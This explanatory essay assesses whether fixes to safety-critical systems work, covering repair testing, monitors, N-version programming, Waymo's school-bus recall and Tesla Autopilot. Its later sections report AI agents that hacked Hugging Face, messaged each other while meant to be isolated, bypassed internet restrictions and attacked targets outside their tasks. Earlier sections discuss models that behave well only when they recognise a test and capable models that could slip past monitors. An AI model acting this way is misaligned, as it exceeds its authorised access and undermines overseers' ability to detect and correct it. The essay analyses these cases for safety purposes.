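In the joint runs and the Claude trial, methods were also rejected if they made a model more likely to say it was being tested. This check would have missed a model that recognised the test but didn't say so. Chen and colleagues did not examine whether the repairs lasted through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models often undergo.

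Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that when work is hard to score, agents may produce convincing research that contains systematic errors, and their overseers may wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Much of this danger doesn't apply to the ten failures, because they already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents would have nothing to work on if a failure were new or too rare to measure. For a maker who has just learned of a failure from a near miss, building a good test for it may be the hardest part of the repair.

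### What a repair test needs

A convincing test uses new variants of the failure, with other trailers, roads and weather, as well as the original trailer scene. Nobody who trains the model or chooses between candidate repairs should see these variants. If the network passes 300 randomly chosen variants without a miss, engineers can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of such cases. The result holds only for the kind of variant they sampled. It also becomes less reliable each time the model fails and they adjust it and retest it on the same cases, because they gradually fit the repair to the test.

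The regression suite should cover behaviour that nobody meant to change, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o. It should also test for overcorrection, such as needless braking after a repair for missed trailers, or refusals of harmless requests after a repair for jailbreaks. For a model that scores 70%, the rule that Chen and colleagues used would need about 8,000 prompts to detect a two-point drop. Comparing the old and new models prompt by prompt takes fewer prompts. If the repaired model newly failed 6% of the prompts and newly passed 4%, about 1,000 prompts would be enough to make the drop statistically significant.

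Any practical test suite would probably miss a side effect as rare as the gantry failure. Testers can look for the most likely side effects by focusing on inputs close to the repaired region, but inputs that seem close to them may not be close in the network's internal representation.

Testers should check whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Counting how often the model mentions being tested helps, but misses cases where it recognises the test without saying so. A stronger check keeps the task the same and varies the signs that it is a test. If the failure returns when the scenario looks real, the training has taught the model to behave well only when it appears to be under test. Testers can build realistic scenarios from records of ordinary use, which are harder to distinguish from real use. There is no comparable reason for a braking network to behave differently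 under test, but it can still learn quirks of a simulator or a test track, so its makers should include recordings from public roads in its tests.

The maker then has to repeat all of these tests after each later round of training, because that training can undo the repair even if no one changes the trailer examples.

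## Whether monitors catch the failures that matter

Tests before release will miss some failures of a repaired network, and after release only a monitor can keep those failures from becoming accidents. The short-range sensor in the hypothetical cars stops the car a metre from the trailer, which lowers p_acc. It also leaves engineers with an undamaged car, a log and a reason to read it, which raises p_fix. If the sensor doesn't detect an obstacle, the manufacturer loses both benefits, and engineers may not learn of the defect until somebody is hurt.

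A monitor can also prevent harm without revealing the defect, or the reverse. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients but gave users little sign of the defect in its code. A flight recorder doesn't prevent an accident, but it helps engineers find the cause. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers may therefore have to treat logging as a critical function. They mention the British Post Office's Horizon system, whose failures were hard to demonstrate conclusively.

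### One blind spot

Bishop's ceiling on lifetime accidents uses the same p_acc for every defect, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a program has ten dangerous defects, one failure in ten leads to a fix, and one failure in 1,000 gets past the monitor. The ceiling is then 10 × 0.001 / 0.1, or 0.1 accidents.

Suppose the monitor misses every failure from one of the ten defects. The other nine still contribute 0.09 accidents, and the tenth will cause at least one if the fleet runs for long enough. Even if engineers are certain to fix it after the first one, the expected total is 1.09, about 11 times the original ceiling. If each accident gives them only the usual one-in-ten chance of a fix, the expected total is 10.09.

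The manufacturer's records might not reveal this. If the tenth defect causes one in 10,000 of the dangerous failures, the average p_acc rises only from 0.001 to 0.0011, and the formula then predicts 0.11 accidents. A defect this rare barely changes the average, but it still causes an accident eventually.

Making the monitor ten times better against the other nine defects would lower the total from 1.09 to 1.009. A second monitor that catches some of the tenth defect's failures would help more, but how much depends on what engineers learn from each near miss. The table gives the chance that the tenth defect causes an accident before engineers fix it, if the fleet stops after each known failure.

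| Share of the tenth defect's failures that the second monitor catches | One near miss in ten leads to a fix | One near miss in two leads to a fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% | 18% |
| 99% | 9% | 2% |

Even with a monitor that catches 90% of the failures, an accident is still more likely than not if engineers rarely find the cause.

### Programs that fail together

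A second monitor could be another program, written by different people to do the same job. Engineers call this approach *N-version programming*. If each program fails once in 10,000 demands and they fail independently, both will fail on the same demand only once in 100 million. With three or more versions, the system can use the majority's answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases and compared their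 outputs with a carefully checked reference program's.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

How much protection a second program offered depended heavily on which program it was. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them too. Another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, but no Virginia program failed on any of those. As a monitor for the first Virginia program, this second Irvine program would have caught all 323 failures. The first Irvine program might have caught none, or it might have caught some, because two programs could fail on the same test with different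 wrong answers. Knight and Leveson counted a test as a failure if any of its 241 results was wrong.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several shared faults.

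Separate teams can make dependent mistakes without ever communicating, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence across all inputs would give only the first term. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails independently on 1% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000, and both fail on one in a million. The second program therefore reduces failures by a factor of 100, rather than the 10,000 expected if failures were independent across all inputs.

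### A larger test of diversity

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the 1986 experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says some of them misdescribed the experiment. The dispute matters less now, because a much larger study also found that separately written programs share failures.

Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, used programs that people around the world had submitted to a programming competition website. They first analysed 36,123 programs written for one problem, then 89,402 written for 60 problems. Van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), reports that pairing reliable programs made undetected failures about 100 times rarer on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. As he removed the worst programs from the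 pool, the remaining programs' failures became more correlated, so pairs fell further short of what independence would predict.

Writing the two programs in different languages helped only a little. Pascal programmers made almost none of the mistakes with "for" loops that were common in C and C++, but most other mistakes were similar in all three languages.

Van der Meulen also tested *run-time checks*, simple tests that a program runs to see whether its own answer is plausible. They helped less than adding a second program did, and whether a check matched the programmers' mistakes was largely luck. However, the checks were as effective in reliable programs as in unreliable ones, so he advises against removing them once a program seems to work.

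The programs in this study were only tens to hundreds of lines long, and most of the programmers were probably students. Commercial software may be more diverse. Van der Meulen describes work by Ilir Gashi, who studied bug reports from four database products. Very few of the bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. But bug reports cover only failures that users noticed and reported.

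Bishop cites both the 1986 experiment and the 2008 study for his hundredfold limit on what diversity can achieve. The limit is a sensible planning figure, but van der Meulen's 100 is an average, and Knight and Leveson's pairs show how far individual cases can differ from an average. Multiplying the limit by Bishop's factor of ten for the pilot also assumes that the pilot copes as well in situations where both programs fail as in others. If those situations are confusing, the pilot may be confused too.

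Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that programs fail independently when reliability must be very high. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in 100 million demands, testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure. A single program with the same target would need as many, so using two different programs may make the system safer without making its safety any easier to demonstrate.

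### Guards that need to see

For systems that contain learned models, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the model less and a *guard* more. A guard is a monitor that checks the system's behaviour while it runs and intervenes if necessary. They distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional methods from guards that also rely on machine learning.

A *geofence* is an example of the first kind. Suppose a learned model flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft strays. Neither system needs information about how the model chooses its route. If both work, they keep the aircraft in the safe area no matter how many defects the model has.

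A driverless car is harder to protect with a monitor. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room to brake, but it needs to know where the other road users are. If that information comes from a learned perception system, errors in perception also affect the check. When the perception system misses a pedestrian, the monitor approves a path that would hit them.

Using several kinds of sensor does not automatically solve this. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). From 5.6 seconds before the impact, its classification of her switched several times between vehicle, unidentified object and bicycle. As a result, its tracking software never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's way of combining sensors particularly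 poor. They say that better methods now exist, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

One compromise is a simple emergency braking system with its own conventional sensors, like the short-range sensor in the hypothetical cars. Engineers can check such a system thoroughly, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Because the braking system is crude, the main system may also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brakes.

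Others argue that a last-second guard doesn't need to recognise 37 kinds of accident, because the car can do little except brake or swerve. That is a good argument for a simple guard, but the guard still needs a way to determine when to act and whether to brake or swerve.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the job. Running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, instead of a road shared with pedestrians, removes the need for learned perception, so engineers can use a guard they know how to check. This gives up some of the usefulness that made people want a driverless bus, but it is probably the most reliable of these options.

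### When AI checks AI

If a guard has to use machine learning, its designers can at least train it on different data and give it a different structure. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is evidence that combinations of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. But they know of no feasible way to show that the members fail independently, and some scenes are hard for all of them.

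Their 2025 paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, extends this concern to large language models. These models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects", so training cannot remove them all and something outside the model has to check its output. For many tasks, that checker will also have to be an AI system. The paper says the checker should differ from the model it checks and be demonstrably more reliable.

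This standard is hard to meet when there are so many defects. Suppose a model has 10,000 dangerous defects and the checker cannot detect 1% of them. Those 100 defects could eventually cause 100 accidents, even if engineers fix each defect after its first accident.

Conventional software can check the results of some tasks it could not do itself. A short program can confirm that a school timetable never puts two classes in one room at the same time, even if only an AI system could have produced the timetable. But conventional software cannot check whether a summary of a patient's medical history includes everything important.

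Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing several versions was once a major obstacle to N-version programming, and that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. But several programs from one model could easily share its misconceptions, and different models may have learned the same mistakes from the same public code. Researchers could measure how independent the versions are by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with models in place of students.

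A monitor can also raise many alarms and still miss the failures that matter. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes 220 runs of an AI system for auditing company accounts. The researchers used artificial documents, some of which contained deliberate errors. Their monitors produced more than 10,000 findings, 243 of them rated critical. Yet the runs with deliberate errors looked no different from the runs without them, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the errors' effects. This is weak evidence about mature products, since the system was at an early stage and several of the researchers work for a company in this field, Reins AI. But it suggests that developers should plant known errors and see whether their monitors find them.

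A sufficiently capable model might also learn to behave in ways its monitor does not recognise, so the monitor's good record of catching accidental failures may not hold for such a model.

### Recording smaller breaches

Safety performance indicators, such as how often cars come within a metre of a pedestrian, can reveal a defect before the monitor has to intervene. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, a guard enforces the main safety claim, that the car will not hit anyone, while an indicator records breaches of a lesser claim that supports it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

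Engineers probably learn less from a breach than from a near miss, but there should be many more breaches. Suppose a defect makes cars pass too close to pedestrians an average of 100 times for every dangerous failure, and each breach gives engineers a 1% chance of fixing the defect. They then have an even chance of removing it before its first dangerous failure, which they could not do by investigating only dangerous failures.

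However, an indicator can miss the same things the car misses. If the car measures its distance from pedestrians with the network that steers it, it will record no breach when it fails to see someone. A bad update that made the network miss more pedestrians could reduce the number of recorded breaches, and the manufacturer might mistake this for an improvement. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate measurement of the distance, for example from another kind of sensor or from people who review a random sample of the cars' video.

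## What repairs have done in driverless cars and AI laboratories

School bus cameras in Austin, Texas, provided a separate measurement of this kind. State law requires drivers to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and the cameras film vehicles that don't. In autumn 2025 the school district found footage of Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped buses. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported this, and the district checked its footage only because of a similar incident in Atlanta.

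The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. A month later, lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo about 19 violations, in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

### How an update caused the problem

Waymo's cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

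This was both a regression and the kind of interaction that concerns Perrow. Moving aside for a bus is usually sensible, and the new prediction method may have been better on average. Staged release did not catch the problem either. Most cars had the new version by mid-September, before the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect, on 22 September.

Waymo's monitoring recorded that event, and nobody issued a citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a fix on all the cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. It knows of 12 citations from the defect, the first three days after that event. Stopping the cars from 22 September until the fix was ready, as the simplest version of Bishop's argument requires, would have prevented all 12 citations.

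The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. On 10 December, Waymo formally recalled the software on 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix.

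### The violations that followed

The violations continued after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least four by late January. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district issued 25 tickets between August and 9 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) describes one more violation on 25 March. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

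These counts allow a rough before-and-after comparison for one city. The number of school weeks is an estimate that leaves out the main holidays.

| Period | School weeks | Known violations in Austin | Violations per school week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 12.5 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 17 November 2025 to 25 March 2026 | 15 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 26 March to 9 November 2026 | 21 | 0, by Waymo's account | 0 |

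Waymo's violation rate fell by about 70% after the November update. If violations occurred at random and nothing had changed, a fall this large would happen less than 1% of the time. So something probably improved, although a parent who saw a Waymo pass a bus in January could reasonably have concluded that the repair had failed.

The repair may have completely removed the defect it targeted. Waymo attributes 12 citations to that defect, so if each of Austin's first 19 violations led to a citation, at least seven had another cause. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* describes footage that starts on 19 August, the first day of term and a month before the first event that Waymo links to the defect. If the other causes remained, seven violations in 12.5 weeks would become about eight in 15 weeks, and the district found seven. The numbers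 are small and the attribution is Waymo's own, but they are consistent with a repair that fully fixed one of several defects.

The third row is stronger evidence of improvement than most quiet periods. At the earlier rate of seven violations in 15 weeks, Waymo would have had about ten in the next 21, and the chance of having none would have been less than one in 10,000. But the claim comes from Waymo and covers citations rather than all violations. Waymo also has not explained which later changes made the difference.

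### The remote assistant's answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, described one of the January violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

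The November correction could not have prevented this, because the software had already stopped the car. The human check, meant to help when the software has low confidence, turned a safe stop into a violation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it may also fault the question, the video the assistant saw, or the software for accepting the answer.

From the roadside, this violation looked just like those caused by the August release, because each time the car slowed or stopped and then drove on. Investigators therefore cannot tell from a count of cars that pass buses whether an old defect has returned or a different one has produced the same behaviour. They need the log from each car, including any messages to and from remote staff.

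They also need to know how often remote staff step in. One wrong answer in 100 would be alarming if remote staff handled every encounter with a stopped bus, but much less so if they handled one in 1,000. Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-car companies for this figure in February 2026, and his office reports that all of them refused to give it.

Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, and that Waymo's cars did better. The 25 tickets up to March correspond to about 35 in a full school year, or 0.35% of 10,000. Waymo's cars therefore did better than those drivers only if they made up more than about 0.35% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Human drivers now commit fewer violations, according to the same official, so Waymo's cars would have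 to make up a larger share of that traffic to do better than them. Neither Waymo nor the district appears to have published the cars' share.

### Why NHTSA reopened the question

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo cars, to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair in all its cars. NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed. It will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

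This seems to conflict with the Austin record, in which only seven of 26 known violations came after the correction, so NHTSA must be relying heavily on incidents elsewhere or on Waymo's own records. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on an anonymous news blog, NHTSA treats the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential in its filing.

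The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the correction, because that period was longer. Roughly 36 school weeks passed between the correction and the new inquiry, compared with 12 or 13 between the start of term and the correction. If the rate had halved everywhere, about 59% of the incidents would still have come after the correction. Waymo also began operating in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in early 2026, so its cars encountered more buses.

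Closer scrutiny can have the same effect. If people noticed one violation in five before the investigation and four in five after it, the true rate would have to fall by three-quarters for the number of known violations to stay level. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the filmed cases are probably a small part of the total, because many districts have no cameras on their buses. Austin's figures are more useful than national ones because the cameras there were running both before and after the repair.

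The best available figure for how often Waymo's cars encounter school buses is a vague one from its safety chief, who said in January that they safely handled "thousands" of encounters a week across the country. If that meant 2,000 to 5,000, the four known violations in Austin in the six or seven school weeks after the update work out to at least one in every 3,000 to 8,000 encounters. The true rate must be higher, because this calculation divides one city's violations by the whole country's encounters.

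### One behaviour and the overall crash rate

None of the violations that Waymo linked to the defect led to a collision, so its crash rate does not include them. If one violation in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child, 100 violations a year would cause an average of one such collision every ten years. That risk would be too small to detect in a company's total crashes, but parents and regulators would rightly want it removed.

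Waymo's overall record is good. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. When reporters asked about the school buses, a spokesperson gave The Independent a similar figure for pedestrians, "12x fewer".

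That answer describes the study accurately but does not address the repair. The study's data end in January 2025, seven months before the release that caused the defect. It also compares Waymo with human drivers, not with earlier versions of Waymo's software, so it cannot show how much the company's corrections have contributed to its crash rate. A company could have a low crash rate because its original design was good, because it repaired defects well, or both.

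The overall rate does show that a car can keep passing stopped school buses without being dangerous in general. Software that is poor at waiting for a bus can still brake quickly for a child. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a Waymo statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

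New kinds of failure have also kept appearing, as Koopman's heavy-tail objection would suggest. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two more recalls in November 2026. One followed a collision in which an officer directing traffic was briefly hidden from a car that had been following the officer's signals. Waymo had already installed the correction for that fault. The other recall concerns cars that enter closed motorway lanes. California barred Waymo from its motorways over such incidents, and the company then stopped using motorways nationwide while it worked on a correction. Withdrawing from motorways is much closer to Bishop's condition than Waymo's response to the school buses was, because cars that stay off motorways cannot enter their closed lanes.

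### Tesla's remedy for inattentive drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards did not keep drivers attentive enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with more warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention.

NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, after analysing 467 crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. It opened a recall query at the same time, because some repaired cars had crashed and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns. In May it asked Tesla about 20 crashes involving cars that had the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

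The 467 crashes happened over almost six years, or about seven a month, and the 20 crashes over less than five months, or about four a month. The lower monthly figure does not show that the update worked, because the two counts may use different criteria, some recent crashes would not yet have reached NHTSA, and the number of cars on the road had changed. NHTSA also noted that Tesla learns mainly about crashes in which an airbag inflates, which are only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Calculating a crash rate would require the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and with its optional part switched on and off.

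This repair works only if it changes what drivers do, so even perfect software would not guarantee that it works. A driver may pay more attention for a month and then get used to the warnings, which would be a small version of Reason's cycle. A test in the first week after the update would not detect this.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the event in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

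The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Only OpenAI could correct the fault, and for at least a week it did not know the fault existed.

OpenAI tightened its controls and paused any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet them. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that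 the company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved.

The July and September failures probably involved different network gaps, so September's was not a recurrence if each gap counts as a separate defect. It was a recurrence if the defect is that OpenAI's agents can reach systems they are not supposed to reach, because the summer's repairs had not removed that defect. This broader definition is more useful to people outside OpenAI, because any gap puts them at risk. The consequences in September were much milder, but two events are far too few to show that OpenAI's controls had improved.

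By 28 September OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. The tests found the problem before customers used the model, which is the best time to find it. But withholding a model prevents exposure to a defect without fixing it. Similarly, a lack of incidents during a pause does not show what will happen when work resumes.

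### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the incidents went back to April and that Anthropic had set the tests up incorrectly. Correcting the setup would prevent accidents caused by that error, but it would not make the models less likely to attack a real target they encountered elsewhere.

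In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 9 September Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident. An incident can be disclosed months after it happens, so this report does not prove that the August changes failed. A company may also disclose more incidents after a scare because it has started to search its old records properly.

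### When the next model replaces the repaired one

Aircraft engineers may spend decades correcting one design, but AI companies often replace a model within months, and the new model may have other defects. New defects weaken both of the main limits on failures after repairs. Bishop's ceiling of N/p_fix failures applies to a fixed set of defects, so it rises each time a company releases a model with new ones. The N/(et) limit on the failure rate falls as exposure t grows, but t returns to zero if none of the new model's defects were in the old one.

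How much this matters depends on the fraction of repairs, c, that still work in the next model. If engineers fix 60% of the defects in each model before replacing it, and each replacement brings 30 new defects, the number of defects at the start of each model's life eventually settles at 30/(0.6c).

| Share of fixes that carry over (c) | Defects at the start of each model's life, in the long run |
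| --- | --- |
| All | 50 |
| Half | 100 |
| A quarter | 200 |

In all three rows, the engineers would see defects disappear at the same percentage rate during each model's life, and might not notice that they had fixed many of them before.

Repairs made outside a model should carry over to later models better than changes to its weights. A network barrier stays in place when the model behind it changes, as does a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Changes to the weights may have to be made again, and experiments on model repair give little evidence on whether such changes survive extensive later training. But a barrier that contained one model may not contain a more capable one, so engineers have to retest it.

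A good record with one AI model is weak evidence about the next, as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show. In simulated tests with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The filters exist to prevent such behaviour in the released product, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use.

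Driverless cars have a milder version of this problem, since Waymo's defect also arrived in a routine release. Most calculations based on miles driven assume that the system doesn't change, and Strigini agrees with Koopman that this is normally wrong. He still finds the calculations useful, because a claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly too optimistic.

### What a company would have to publish

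Waymo would need to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met each week and how many they passed illegally, broken down by software version and city. It would have to use the same method to find violations throughout, preferably one that did not depend on the car recognising the bus. It should also give the date and cause of each violation, so that readers could tell a remote assistant's mistake from a software fault.

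The November 2025 update allowed a particularly good comparison, because for 12 days some cars had the correction and others did not, while the weather, school timetable and press attention were the same for both groups. If Waymo chose the first cars to update more or less at random, the difference between the groups would fairly measure the update's effect. It would not isolate the effect of the repair, because the update also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses.

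Twelve days may have been too short to detect the update's effect. If cars without the update passed one stopped bus in 1,000 and the update cut that rate by 70%, Waymo would need about 20,000 encounters with each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. At a few thousand encounters a week, that would take a couple of months. Engineers could get an earlier indication by running both versions on recordings of the same encounters, though a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision.

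AI companies would need to count hours of agent activity, or tasks attempted, separately for each model and each level of access to outside systems. They would also have to report attempts that a barrier stopped. If they publish only successful break-ins, nobody can tell whether a model behaved better or the barrier was stronger. Before replacing a repaired model, they could run the old and new versions on the same private set of scenarios, including new variants of every past incident. The Security Institute's comparison of Astra with Sol shows that an outside body can do this before release.
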